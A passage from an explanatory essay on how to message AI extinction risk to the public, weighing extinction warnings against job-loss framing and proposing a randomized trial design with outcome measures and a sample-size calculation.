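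The objection is weaker against campaigners who care about both kinds of harm and say so. Job losses and harm to children are real problems, and starting with them isn't dishonest. The essay also doesn't want people to stop talking about extinction. It praises ControlAI, a campaign group whose three-person team used the extinction argument to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. Warnings of extinction might work well on politicians, who can act on the danger, and poorly on a public that feels it can't.

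Attention to extinction rose in 2026, even before the alarming polls of September. Trippenbach and colleagues had little of this evidence when they wrote in November 2025 that three years of warnings had failed to mobilize the public, but they noted that searches for "AI extinction" were growing from a very low base.

People who pay more attention to AI's risks don't necessarily act on them, and Jain found that few voters treated AI as a priority. It is also unclear whether the warnings caused the rise in attention. If Engagious is right, the Hugging Face break-in may have raised it more than experts' statements did.

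Each side can also cite a trend in its favor. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* says the Seismic Foundation found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, say such concern has held steady at around 60%. The figures probably differ because people were asked different questions, and neither trend shows the effect of a particular message.

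### What a decisive trial would measure

A better trial would separate how large a harm is from how close it feels. Researchers could randomly assign people to one of four messages:

| | Limited harm | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Close | A neighbor loses her job to AI this year | A family dies from a nerve agent that AI designed |
| Remote | AI slowly reduces employment around the world | AI causes human extinction at some point this century |

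If both messages in the top row did better than those in the bottom row, campaigners could keep warning about catastrophe but make the warnings more concrete. If both messages in the left column did better than those in the right, the size of the catastrophe would be what weakens the messages. A fifth group could get the Engagious sequence, which moves from current harms to a real incident to extinction, and a sixth could read about something unrelated to AI.

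A study comparing these messages would need to define AI the same way in all of them. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a pilot survey on how people understand AI, which the institute ran because its earlier research had found that the public understood the technology poorly. Researchers would also want to know that their questions can detect a change. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes a "Doomsday" group for this purpose, who read articles about severe risks from AI. If even their answers didn't change, the method would probably be too insensitive.

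The trial should measure several outcomes, because a message can succeed on one and fail on another:

- how likely people think extinction by AI is
- whether they name AI unprompted as one of the country's most important problems
- whether they support a law aimed at extinction, such as a ban on building superintelligence, and one aimed at jobs, such as paid retraining
- whether they sign a real petition for the law aimed at extinction, on a website outside the survey
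- whether any of these effects remain two months later

The petition is the most important, because it tests whether a message about jobs produces support for preventing extinction. Suppose 10% of people sign after one message and 12% after another. To detect that difference with 80% probability, researchers would need about

2.8² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 0.02² ≈ 3,800 people

in each group, or about 23,000 in all six. That is a lot for research on AI messages, but fewer than half as many as took part in the 63-country climate study.

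Surveys also pay people to read messages they might otherwise ignore. Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Tell don't ask*, avoided this problem by working with the climate group Extinction Rebellion to test messages on more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. A similar trial for AI could count how many people stop to read a message and how many of those readers act.

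Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people see each of two advertisements for a petition against extinction. The one about jobs gets 300 readers, and 2% of them sign, giving 6 signatures. The one about extinction gets 100 readers, and 8% of them sign, giving 8. The jobs message attracts three times as many readers, and the extinction message would get four times as many signatures in a survey where everyone had to read it, but in practice they would differ by only two signatures per 1,000 people.
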